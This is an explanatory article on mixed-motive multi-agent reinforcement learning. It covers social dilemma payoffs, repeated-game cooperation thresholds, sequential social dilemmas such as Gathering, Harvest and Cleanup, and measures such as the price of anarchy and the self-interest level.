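# Mixed-motive multi-agent reinforcement learning: how self-interested agents can be brought to cooperate

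## What are mixed-motive games, and how do agents learn in them?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment, and each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do.

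How hard this is depends on how the agents' rewards relate to one another. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) uses a division that goes back to the economist Thomas Schelling. In a common-interest game, every agent receives the same reward, so no agent can gain at another's expense and the only difficulty is coordination. In a zero-sum game such as chess, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. For example, two self-driving cars heading for the same gap in traffic both lose from a crash, but each would rather go first. Du and colleagues call the other agents in a mixed-motive game "co-players" and keep "opponent" for zero-sum games.

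Conflicting interests create problems that don't arise in pure coordination. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists trust, deception and commitment among them, and gives the example of a driver in heavy traffic who wants to cross several lanes. The driver in the next lane would make room, but only for someone who will keep moving across instead of staying in front. Both would benefit from this deal, but nothing makes the merging driver keep moving once the gap has opened.

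### The partially observable stochastic game

The standard model for this setting is the partially observable stochastic game, also called a partially observable Markov game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines it by the parts below, illustrated here with the two cars.

- A set of agents.
- A set of states. A state is a full description of the world at one moment, here the position and speed of every car, together with a probability for each possible starting state.
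- A set of actions for each agent (accelerate, brake, change lane). All agents choose at the same time, and their choices together make up the joint action.
- A transition function, which gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and the joint action.
- A set of observations for each agent, and an observation function that gives the probability of what each one sees. A car's sensors pick up its neighbours and miss whatever is behind the lorry.
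- A reward function for each agent, which may depend on the state and on everybody's actions. One car's reward might be its own progress, minus a large penalty for a collision.
- A discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. It assigns a probability to each action, given everything that the agent itself has seen and done so far. The agent's goal is to maximise its expected return:

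expected return = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are that agent's own rewards at successive steps. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. E is the average over the chance events in the world and in all the agents' policies, so an agent's return depends on its co-players' policies as well as its own.

Partial observability is a worse problem for an agent with co-players than for an agent alone. A lone agent can summarize its history as a set of probabilities over the possible states without losing anything. Garrido-Merchán points out that this no longer works with co-players. A co-player's next action depends on what it has seen, which the agent has not. The agent would need beliefs about the world and about everyone else's histories, including what those histories suggest about its own.

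Agents that share a reward function have a best joint policy, at least in principle, but "best" no longer has a single meaning once their reward functions differ. Game theorists instead look for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of policies where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy, though the outcome can still be bad for every agent.

### Greed, fear and the Prisoner's Dilemma

The smallest mixed-motive games have two agents, a single step and two actions, conventionally called "cooperate" and "defect". A symmetric game of this kind has four payoffs. Each agent gets R, the reward, if both cooperate, and P, the punishment, if both defect. If one defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff.

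Such a game is a social dilemma if it meets four conditions, which *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) sets out as follows:

1. R > P. Mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S. Mutual cooperation beats cooperating alone.
3. 2R > T + S. The pair earns more by cooperating than by having one exploit the other, so taking turns at exploitation is no substitute.
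4. T > R, or P > S, or both. There is some reason to defect.

The fourth condition covers two separate motives for defecting. If T > R, an agent gains by defecting against a cooperator, which the literature calls greed. If P > S, an agent that expects its co-player to defect does better by defecting too, which is called fear. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) measures greed as T − R and fear as P − S, and sorts the classic games by which of the two is present. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* states explicitly that the terms refer only to differences between payoffs, so they imply nothing about an agent's feelings.

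The running example is the Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1. Each cell lists the agent's own payoff first.

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

All four conditions hold. Cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and raises the co-player's by 3, and both players receive 1 regardless. Without that flat 1, this is what biologists call the donation game, with cost c = 1 and benefit b = 3. Two versions of the other classic games are shown next to it here, with payoffs that Garrido-Merchán uses.

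| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 6 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 |

In Chicken, the only motive to defect is greed, since an agent facing a defector does better to give way. In the Stag Hunt, the only motive is fear, because an agent gains nothing by abandoning a cooperative partner, but hunting the stag alone is the worst outcome.

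In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents have both shared and conflicting interests, which makes cooperation hard to achieve. Against a cooperator, defecting yields 4 and cooperating yields 3. Against a defector, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. Defecting yields 1 more in either case, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game. Each agent then receives 1 instead of the 3 it would receive if both cooperated, and their collective return, the sum of all agents' returns, is 2 instead of 6.

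### What repetition changes

Suppose the same two agents play this game repeatedly with no known last round, and each sees what the other did. A policy can then depend on past moves. The simplest cooperative policy is the grim trigger, which cooperates until the co-player defects and then defects forever.

If both agents follow it, each earns 3 at every step, a return of 3/(1 − γ). An agent that defects gets 4 once and then 1 at every later step, a return of 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is the better choice when

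3/(1 − γ) ≥ 4 + γ/(1 − γ),

which simplifies to γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 1/3. At γ = 0.2 cooperating is worth 3.75 and defecting 4.25. At γ = 0.5 the figures are 6 and 5. The threat is credible because carrying it out requires no sacrifice: against a co-player that will defect forever, defecting is the best reply anyway.

Cooperation breaks down if both agents know which round is last. They have no future cooperation to lose in that round, so both defect. This removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

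Sustaining cooperation with milder punishments can require more patient agents. Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates after both agents made the same choice and defects after they made different ones, so a single defection leads to one round of mutual defection before cooperation resumes. In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) derive its condition for the donation game, γ > c/(b − c), which gives a threshold of 1/2 in the running example. Tit-for-tat, which copies the co-player's last move, is a best reply to itself from γ = 1/3 upwards as long as neither agent defects by mistake. But Geng and colleagues show that above that threshold, an agent facing tit-for-tat does best to cooperate unconditionally, even just after the co-player has defected, so learning leads the pair away from tit-for-tat.

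So cooperation can be an equilibrium among entirely selfish agents, but so can many other outcomes. The folk theorem, which Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved for discounted games in 1986, applies to sufficiently patient players who see each other's actions and share a source of randomness. In the running example, it implies that every feasible pair of average payoffs above 1 for both agents is the outcome of some equilibrium, including 3 each, or 3.6 for one agent and 1.1 for the other. Always defecting is also an equilibrium at every discount factor. Garrido-Merchán reasonably concludes that the statement "the agents reached an equilibrium" of such a game conveys almost nothing.

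### How a naive learner learns

Learning could stop at an equilibrium, but whether agents reach one depends on how they learn. The simplest approach is independent learning, in which each agent, called a naive learner, runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm and treats its co-players as a fixed part of the environment. Most naive learners use one of two families of algorithm.

In Q-learning, the agent estimates the return it can expect from each action in each situation, using a table or a neural network. After acting, it moves the relevant estimate slightly towards the sum of the reward it just received and the discounted value of the best action in the next situation. It usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks at random to explore.

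In policy-gradient learning, the agent directly adjusts the probabilities of its actions. After playing, it makes the actions that led to higher returns more likely. Actor-critic methods, a common variant, also learn to estimate how good each situation is and use that estimate to guide these adjustments.

The running example shows what this does in a dilemma. Let the agent cooperate with probability p and the co-player with probability q. Multiplying out the payoff table gives the agent an expected payoff of

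1 − p + 3q.

The agent controls only p, and increasing p lowers its payoff whatever q is. So a policy-gradient learner lowers p, and its co-player lowers q for the same reason. When both reduce their cooperation by 0.1, each gains 0.1 from its own change but loses 0.3 from the other's, so both payoffs fall from 3 towards 1. All the gains from cooperation come from the term 3q, which a naive learner has no way to influence.

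Q-learners face the same incentive but can still cooperate often, so a high cooperation rate in an experiment is weak evidence that cooperating earns more. In the one-shot donation game, Geng and colleagues found a second resting point where agents cooperate more often than they defect. It exists when the rate of random exploration is below 1 − √(c/b), about 0.42 for the numbers used here, and agents reach it if their initial estimates are optimistic enough. Defecting is still the better action at that point, but the agents explore too little to correct their biased estimates. With more exploration, the cooperation disappears.

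### Non-stationarity

A naive learner treats its co-players as a fixed part of the environment. This is correct if they have stopped learning, and the agent then faces an ordinary single-agent problem with the usual guarantees. During training, however, all the agents are learning, and whenever one improves its policy, the consequences of every other agent's actions change. This non-stationarity removes the basis for the proofs that Q-learning converges in the single-agent case.

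Agents that learn at the same time can keep adjusting to each other indefinitely without converging. Garrido-Merchán gives the example of a zero-sum game in which two agents choose numbers x and y, and one receives xy while the other receives −xy. The equilibrium is at x = y = 0. If the agents start from x = y = 1 and follow their gradients in steps of 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium grows from about 1.4 to about 3.8 over two hundred steps. A smaller step size slows this growth but doesn't stop it. In other games, the policies cycle while the average reward stays constant, so a flat learning curve doesn't prove that learning has finished.

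Some researchers think non-stationarity can also be useful. Du and colleagues cite an argument by Leibo and others that a growing population can keep agents from getting stuck in the same behaviour, because changing co-players force them to keep trying new things. This holds only under certain conditions.

### Why learners may miss the good equilibrium

When a game has several equilibria, the one the agents reach depends on their starting points, noise and the learning rule. The definition of equilibrium does not determine which one they reach. Game theorists call this problem equilibrium selection.

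Two naive learners start the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by acting at random. Neither follows a grim trigger yet, so neither punishes defection or rewards cooperation. Against a co-player that cooperates half the time regardless, cooperating yields an average of 1.5 per round and defecting yields 2.5, so each agent learns to defect. Once both defect, an agent that cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1. The cooperative equilibrium exists only if both agents already reciprocate, and early in training nothing rewards them for learning to do so.

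Agents can fail to cooperate even without greed. In the Stag Hunt above, suppose the co-player hunts the stag with probability p. Hunting the stag is then worth 1 + 3p on average, and hunting the hare is worth 3 for certain. The stag is better only if p is above 2/3, so an agent that is unsure of its partner chooses the hare. Garrido-Merchán computed how often a noisy learning rule leads the pair to each outcome in this game. With a lot of noise, both hunted the stag 26% of the time and the hare 43%. With less noise the figures were 11.5% and 85%, and with almost none the pair hunted the hare 99.995% of the time. Even with more data or a bigger network, learners of this kind would settle on the equilibrium that best withstands a partner's mistakes (the risk-dominant one), even when another equilibrium gives both of them a higher payoff.

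Even agents with very little memory can reach several different equilibria. For agents that remember only the previous round of the donation game, *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* lists four types of symmetric equilibrium: both cooperate, both defect, they alternate, or they play equalizers, strategies that fix the co-player's payoff whatever the co-player does. Agents with no memory cannot reciprocate, and two such agents can sustain only mutual defection. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a reported cooperation rate reflects the agents' memory and discount factor at least as much as the learning algorithm under test. In the running example, finding defection at γ = 0.2 and cooperation at γ = 0.5 may simply reflect the threshold of γ = 1/3.

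Self-interested agents can still learn to cooperate. Geng and colleagues simulated pairs of Q-learners in the repeated donation game, where each agent could see both players' previous moves. Always defecting was an equilibrium, yet the agents could leave it and learn win-stay, lose-shift. Each update used a limited batch of experience, and random variation between batches was enough to move the agents out of mutual defection. The grim trigger did worse despite its lower threshold, because it becomes unstable when agents are very patient and rarely explore, whereas win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperation after both have defected. The result is encouraging, but the setting was very simple, with two agents, two actions, four possible observations and no hidden moves.

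## When do self-interested learners fight or exhaust what they share?

In a matrix game, an agent defects by picking a single action. To overfish a lake, a crew has to find the fish, handle the nets and get there before the other boats, day after day, so a crew that is bad at fishing can't overfish even if it tries. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, proposed a class of games that captures this. They treat "cooperate" and "defect" as descriptions of whole policies, so an agent must learn how to carry out a strategy while it is still learning which strategy earns more reward. Cooperation can also come in degrees, and an agent can often see what its co-player is starting to do before committing to a strategy of its own.

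### The sequential social dilemma

The definition starts from a partially observable stochastic game with two agents and two sets of policies that do not overlap. One set counts as cooperating and the other as defecting. Write V(a, b) for the expected return of an agent that follows policy a while its co-player follows policy b. A cooperating policy C and a defecting policy D then give four numbers:

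- R = V(C, C)
- S = V(C, D)
- T = V(D, C)
- P = V(D, D)

The game is a sequential social dilemma if these numbers meet the four conditions that define a social dilemma in a matrix game, for at least one starting state.

Researchers decide which policies count as cooperative by choosing a measure of behaviour, such as how often an agent attacks, and two cut-off values. Policies that score below the lower value count as cooperation, those above the upper value count as defection, and those in between count as neither. A researcher who chooses a different measure may reach a different conclusion about the same game.

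In a world with moving agents and thousands of possible situations, nobody can work out the four returns on paper. Leibo and colleagues estimated them by simulation:

1. Train pairs of agents in many versions of the environment, some of which encourage cooperation and some defection.
2. Measure how the trained agents behave and sort their policies into the two sets.
3. Draw policies from the sets and play them against each other for one episode, in all four combinations.
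4. Average the returns for each combination, and repeat until the averages settle.

They call the resulting table an empirical payoff matrix. If the averages were R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, the empirical game would be the Prisoner's Dilemma from the running example, however complicated the underlying environment.

Such a table covers only the policies put into it, and a policy outside both sets might beat them all. *Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (Smith, Anthony and Wellman, 2021) studies methods that address this by extending the table. These methods find an equilibrium of the current empirical game, train a new policy to do as well as possible against it, add that policy to the table, and repeat. Leibo and colleagues used only two sets, so their matrices compare only the two kinds of behaviour that their training conditions produced.

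### Gathering

In Gathering, two agents walk around a grid and collect apples, each worth a reward of 1. A collected apple grows back after a fixed number of steps. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits "tag" the co-player, removing it from the game for a set time. Neither agent gains or loses reward from a tag, so the only reason to fire is to have the apples to oneself for a while.

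The agents were naive learners. Each used Q-learning to train its own small neural network (a deep Q-network), which had two hidden layers of 32 units. An agent saw 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, an episode lasted 1,000 steps, and the default discount factor was 0.99. Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 40 million steps under many combinations of apple regrowth time and the time a tagged agent stays out. They measured aggressiveness as the number of beam shots divided by the time both agents were in play.

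Agents learned highly aggressive policies when apples were scarce or time-outs were long, and more peaceful ones when apples were plentiful or time-outs were short. The differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When further training changed how often agents fired, it almost always made them fire more.

To build the payoff matrix, Leibo and colleagues took cooperating policies from worlds with plentiful apples and short time-outs, and defecting policies from worlds with scarce apples and long time-outs. They then matched these policies against each other at every combination of settings. Some combinations produced no dilemma, but most of those that did produced a Prisoner's Dilemma, with both motives for defecting. Greed comes from the chance to remove a peaceful rival and take all the apples, and fear from the risk of being removed. P is above S because two aggressive agents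 tend to take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does.

### Wolfpack

In Wolfpack, by contrast, cooperating takes more skill than defecting. Two agents, the wolves, chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance (the capture radius) receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The larger reward represents the wolves' ability to protect the carcass together from scavengers, which may take it from a lone wolf. Leibo and colleagues measured cooperation by the average number of wolves present at a capture. Increasing either the bonus for joint captures or the capture radius raised this average.

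The wolves learned two ways to cooperate. In some runs they met first and then hunted together. In others, one wolf found the prey and waited beside it for the other to arrive. The empirical payoff matrices varied more than those in Gathering and included examples of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

### Why larger networks fought more in one game and less in the other

Leibo and colleagues then changed the agents while keeping the environments fixed. Agents with larger neural networks were more aggressive in Gathering but hunted alone less often in Wolfpack.

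Their explanation is that some behaviours are harder to learn than others. An agent can collect apples in peace while almost ignoring its co-player, but to tag a moving rival it must track the rival and aim. In Wolfpack, hunting together requires attention to the partner, while hunting alone does not. In both games the larger network helped with the harder behaviour, which was defection in the apple game and cooperation in Wolfpack. The explanation fits the results, but no experiment tested it by varying the difficulty of aiming or of joint hunting on its own.

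A payoff matrix can't represent this. Both games contain Prisoner's Dilemmas, so anyone who modelled them only by their matrices would expect the same change to the agents to have the same effect in both. Because the effect differs between the games, one can't say in general whether more capable learners cooperate more.

Agents also defected less in both games when they stored more experience. Each agent learned from a memory of recent transitions, and Leibo and colleagues compared memories of 100,000 and 1,000,000 transitions. They suggest that in Gathering, more experience of the other agent helps with dodging the beam more than with aiming it, while in Wolfpack it gives the wolves more opportunity to learn to hunt together.

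DeepMind's *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary for general readers, describes trained agents like these as an approximation to the rational actor of economics. This overstates the similarity, because a perfectly rational actor would choose the same strategy whether or not it was hard to learn, and these agents didn't. The paper itself makes the narrower claim that Q-learning can model at most the part of cooperation that arises from habit.

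### Why patient agents defected more

In both games, agents with a higher discount factor γ, which value the future more, were quicker to defect. Leibo and colleagues think this happens in Gathering because an agent that tags its rival spends time chasing and aiming now but can collect apples without competition later. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents left each other alone, since one agent couldn't have collected all the apples.

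This looks like the opposite of what happens in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation requires patience. Geng and colleagues found that patience supports cooperation in several other settings, including one that resembles a shared resource. In that setting, two agents play a donation game in a world that is either productive or degraded. An agent that cooperates gives up c in either state, and its co-player gains b_A in the productive state but only b_B in the degraded one. The world is productive in the next round if both agents cooperate and degraded if either defects.

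Suppose both agents always cooperate, and one of them considers defecting once. It saves c now and loses b_A − b_B in the next round, after which the world has recovered. Cooperating is better when

γ > c/(b_A − b_B).

With the simulation values c = 1, b_A = 5 and b_B = 2, the threshold is 1/3. Language models seem to behave similarly. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) tested discount factors of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.99 in a repeated donation game, and most of the models cooperated more when the discount factor was higher.

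These games differ from Gathering mainly in the order in which gains and losses arrive, and patience favours the behaviour whose gains come later. In the running example, defecting against a grim trigger brings an immediate gain and a later loss, so a patient agent cooperates. For Gathering, suppose that an agent gives up one apple now by firing, and that the rival's absence then brings it half an extra apple at each of the next ten steps. Those extra apples are worth about 0.5 apples today at γ = 0.5, so firing is a net loss, but about 2.9 at γ = 0.9, so it is a net gain.

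The agents also differ in what they can respond to. Agents that remember the last round can punish a defection, and in the two-state game the deterioration of the environment has a similar effect. The Gathering agents chose their actions based only on what was in view at that moment. An agent with no record of who tagged whom can't retaliate for past tags or reward a peaceful rival, so its rivals have little to gain later by staying peaceful. Finally, cooperating and defecting in the games of Geng and colleagues are single actions that every agent can perform from the start, so agents don't have to learn a skill such as aiming.

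Garrido-Merchán warns that the discount factor can decide whether agents cooperate. The Gathering results suggest that whether a higher discount factor helps or hurts cooperation depends on the game. The investment account doesn't fully explain this, because waiting for a partner in Wolfpack also takes time now and brings a larger reward later, so patient wolves should have cooperated more. Instead they hunted alone more often, and Leibo and colleagues don't explain why.

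Patience also does less in larger groups. Geng and colleagues extended the two-state world to groups of k agents who contribute to a common pot. The pot is multiplied by r_A in the productive state or r_B in the degraded one and split equally. In the productive state, the chance of degradation equals the share of agents who defect, so one defector among k raises it by only 1/k. Recovery requires everyone to cooperate. Always cooperating is then stable only if

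k < r_A + γ(r_A − r_B),

provided that γ(r_A − r_B) is at least 1. With r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, the right-hand side is about 4.4. Groups of four can sustain cooperation and groups of five can't, although the agents are almost as patient as they can be.

### Schelling diagrams for more than two agents

A payoff matrix becomes unmanageable with many agents because it needs a separate dimension for each. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) uses a simpler picture, the Schelling diagram, which Thomas Schelling introduced in 1973. The diagram assumes that an agent's return depends only on its own choice and on how many co-players cooperate. It has two lines, one for the return from cooperating and one for the return from defecting.

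The running example extends easily to five agents. Let each cooperator pay 1 to create a benefit of 3, which the other four agents share equally, and let everyone receive a flat 1 as before. The two lines are then:

| Co-players who cooperate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 0 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 3 |
| Agent defects | 1 | 1.75 | 2.5 | 3.25 | 4 |

The first and last columns contain the four payoffs of the two-player game. In every column, an agent gets 1 more by defecting, but each agent that switches to cooperating adds 2 to the collective return.

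Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used these diagrams to define the sequential social dilemma for N agents. Write C(k) for the average return of a cooperating agent and D(k) for that of a defecting agent when k of its co-players cooperate. The conditions are:

1. C(N − 1) > D(0). Everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect.
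2. C(N − 1) > C(0). Cooperating with everyone is better than cooperating alone.
3. D(k) > C(k) when k is small (fear), when k is large (greed), or both.

The five-agent example meets all three conditions, with both fear and greed. The two-player definition also requires mutual cooperation to be better than taking turns exploiting each other, but that requirement has no counterpart here.

Hughes and colleagues call a dilemma "intertemporal" if defecting is also the best choice in the short run, so that the selfish action brings an immediate reward and the damage comes later. Most familiar problems with shared resources are intertemporal. Gathering is not, at least if firing the beam counts as defecting, because an agent looking only a few steps ahead would just collect apples.

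### Harvest and Cleanup

Many later experiments use Hughes and colleagues' versions of two games. Each game has five agents on a grid, each agent sees a 15-by-15-square window, and each apple gives a reward of 1. One is a commons dilemma, in which agents are tempted to take too much of something they share. The other is a public goods dilemma, in which someone has to make a sacrifice to provide something everyone can use.

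In Harvest, the commons dilemma, apples grow in patches, and an apple regrows faster when more apples remain within two squares of its spot. If none remain there, nothing grows back until the game resets after 1,000 steps. An earlier version by Perolat and colleagues, called the commons game, has the same structure but different regrowth rates. The table gives the chance per step that an apple reappears.

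| Apples nearby | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 or 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 0 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Commons game | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

In Harvest, an apple takes 20 steps on average to regrow in a spot with three neighbouring apples, and 200 in a spot with one. An agent cooperates by leaving apples alone where few remain, but another agent may take them.

In Cleanup, the public goods dilemma, apples grow in a field only if a river some distance away is clean enough. In each step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5, until it covers 40% of the water. Apples grow more slowly as waste builds up, and they stop growing when it reaches 40%. Agents can remove waste with a cleaning beam, but doing so earns them nothing and keeps them away from the field. The river starts with so much waste that no apples grow until agents clean it.

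Agents in both games can also fine one another with a beam, which reduces the user's reward by 1 and, if it hits, the target's by 50. Unlike tagging, it does not remove the target from the game.

Ordinary actor-critic learners failed to find a good outcome for the group in either game, so Hughes and colleagues had no cooperators for their Schelling diagrams. They made some by changing the rules. In Harvest, they blocked some agents from picking apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they took the cleaning beam away from some agents and gave the others a small share of the group's reward. The diagrams confirmed that both games are social dilemmas, at least for policies produced this way.

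Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, repeated the exercise with faster software and a more recent learning algorithm. In an open version of Harvest, agents trained on their own rewards reached a mean return of 67, compared with 420 for agents that all received the group's total. In Cleanup, the mean returns were 0 and 970. For the Schelling diagrams, they used agents trained on the group's total as cooperators and agents trained on their own rewards as defectors.

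In Cleanup the diagram showed greed. Apples grew only with at least three cooperators, and once enough agents were cleaning, the others did better picking apples. Harvest showed fear. An agent did best to hold back if all the others did, but if some were defecting, it did better to join them. This is a little surprising, since people usually attribute the tragedy of the commons to greed. But the defectors in these runs typically ate the last apple of a patch, which ruined it for everyone, including themselves. On the open map, a single agent doing this caused severe losses for the rest. The diagram doesn't include a subtler defector that takes more than its share but never the last apple, and such an agent might well profit among cooperators.

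The same two failures appear when the agents are current language models. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, found that every team stripped the orchard in a Harvest variant, and that in nearly every team in a Cleanup variant, fewer and fewer agents did the cleaning.

### When aggression protected the resource

Perolat and colleagues used their commons game to track how a shared resource changes as agents learn. As in Gathering, each agent was an independent deep Q-network and could tag others with a beam. One hit removed the target from the game for 25 steps, and the tagger lost only the time it spent tagging.

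An individual agent's return says little about how the group is doing, so they tracked four measures:

- Efficiency is the sum of all agents' returns divided by the length of the episode.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the returns. It is 1 if all agents earn the same. For two agents that earn 4 and 0, it is 0.5.
- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their rewards. It falls if they eat everything early.
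- Peace is the average number of agents in play, which falls when agents tag one another.

An agent alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably, so the algorithm can learn restraint when the agent itself gets all the benefit. Groups went through three phases. For about the first 900 episodes, the agents were clumsy and apples stayed plentiful. They found no use for tagging and gave it up. Then they all became so good at harvesting that they emptied the map about halfway through each episode, which left every agent worse off. At the worst point, they collected fewer than half as many apples as when they had been moving at random.

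From about episode 1,500, efficiency and sustainability rose because agents fought. Agents discovered that tagging a rival when apples were scarce left more for them, then learned to do it when apples were less scarce too. Peace declined steadily, while efficiency and sustainability eventually rose slightly above their original levels. Agents in time-out don't eat, so tagging reduced the number of harvesters at any one time and gave the apples time to regrow. Perolat and colleagues checked this by training agents without the beam. Those agents stayed peaceful, but they ended with much lower sustainability and often ran out of apples before the end of the episode.

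So aggression can protect a shared resource, even though none of the agents was trying to do so. It couldn't have worked this way in Gathering, where an apple grows back after a fixed delay however many others are left. The comparison is also a warning about sorting policies by how often they fire. In Gathering, that measure picks out the agents that harm the other player. In the commons game, it would put the label "defector" on the behaviour that kept the apples growing. (The names don't help here: Smith and colleagues refer to the commons game as "Gathering".)

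Tagging also allowed agents to claim territory. When only one agent in a group of twelve had the beam, it learned to patrol a small part of the map and drive the others out. It harvested this area sustainably, because whatever it left was still there later. The other eleven depleted most of the remaining map and earned less. Perolat and colleagues note that people have divided up fisheries and laboratory versions of the game in a similar way.

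When all twelve agents could tag, returns were more unequal on maps where walls left some regions with a single entrance, which made them easy to defend. The first agent to learn how to guard a region took most of the apples for a long time. On one of these maps the others eventually caught up, but where one region was richer than the rest, they never did. On maps with extra entrances or no walls, learning first brought no such advantage.

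Schelling diagrams for taggers and non-taggers suggest that the agents ended up fighting too much. After 500 episodes, an additional tagger raised everyone else's returns. By 3,000 episodes, an agent earned more by tagging, no matter what the others did, so the only equilibrium was for all of them to tag. But the average return was highest when seven agents did not tag.

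## How far apart are the agents' objectives, and how much must they be merged?

A Schelling diagram can show that selfish policies hurt the group, but not how much agents must value one another's rewards before they will cooperate. In some games a slight interest is enough, while in others agents must value a co-player's reward almost as much as their own.

Agents' objectives are aligned when each agent's best policy is also best for the group. In the weak form of this condition, the best outcome for the group is a Nash equilibrium. For example, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when two patient agents both play the grim trigger. In the strong form, cooperating is dominant, so it is an agent's best choice whatever its co-players do. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) count a social dilemma as resolved only in the strong form, because agents that face several equilibria may still end up in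 a bad one.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium of a game with the best outcome that perfectly coordinated agents could reach. Gemp, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *D3C*, define it for losses, as the total loss at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total loss. With rewards, the fraction turns over:

price of anarchy = best collective return / collective return at the worst equilibrium

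In the one-shot running example, the best collective return is 6 and the only equilibrium yields 2, so the price of anarchy is 3. A value of 1 would mean that selfish agents achieve the best collective return even at the worst equilibrium.

The price of anarchy measures the worst equilibrium rather than the typical outcome. Repeating the game doesn't lower it, because always defecting remains an equilibrium however patient the agents are.

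The price of anarchy also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale, although shifting zero doesn't change the agents' incentives. In the running example, each agent receives a flat reward of 1. Without it, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to the pair and mutual defection 0, so the price of anarchy is infinite. With a flat reward of 10 instead, the totals are 24 and 20, and the price of anarchy is 1.2.

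### Reward exchange and the self-interest level

A different measure asks how much the agents would have to share before cooperation became their best choice. Under reward exchange, each agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among its co-players. If every agent does this,

new reward = s × own reward + (1 − s) × average reward of the co-players.

The total reward stays the same. Agents share nothing at s = 1 and split the total equally at s = 1/n, where n is the number of agents. This equal split is known as a common or team reward.

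For the two agents in the running example, the new payoffs are:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3s + 3(1 − s) = 3 | 0s + 4(1 − s) = 4 − 4s |
| Agent defects | 4s + 0(1 − s) = 4s | 1s + 1(1 − s) = 1 |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator if 3 > 4s, and against a defector if 4 − 4s > 1. Both conditions reduce to s < 3/4. At s = 0.7, for example, cooperating yields 3 instead of 2.8 against a cooperator and 1.2 instead of 1 against a defector, so cooperation is dominant. At s = 3/4, the agent is indifferent.

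This limit of 3/4 is the game's self-interest level, s*. Willis and colleagues introduced it to measure how far individual and group incentives diverge. A high level means agents need to share only a little. Unlike the price of anarchy, it doesn't change when every payoff rises by the same amount.

The version of Chicken introduced with the running example has a self-interest level of 4/5. In the Stag Hunt, no amount of reward sharing makes hunting the stag dominant. The pair earns 4 in total if only one agent hunts the stag and 6 if both hunt the hare, so even agents with a common reward prefer the hare if they expect their partner to choose it. Willis and colleagues wouldn't call this version of the Stag Hunt a social dilemma, since they require every extra cooperator to raise the collective return.

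Sharing still helps in the Stag Hunt. With a common reward, each agent gets 4 if both hunt the stag, 2 if only one does, and 3 if both hunt the hare. Hunting the stag is then the better choice if the partner does so with probability above 1/3, compared with 2/3 without sharing. This makes hunting the stag together the safer equilibrium, which noisy learners tend to reach.

### How much must larger groups share?

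In the five-agent version of the running example, a cooperator pays 1 and each of its four co-players gains 0.75. The self-interest level is then 3/7, or about 0.43. With a cost c, a total benefit b and n agents, the general formula is

s* = b / (b + c(n − 1)).

For a hundred agents, the self-interest level is just under 3%. Most of the drop comes from the number of co-players who each get a share, so the low figure doesn't mean that cooperation in a large group requires exceptionally altruistic agents. An agent's choices depend on how much it values a co-player's reward relative to its own. At the self-interest level, that ratio is c/b = 1/3, regardless of group size.

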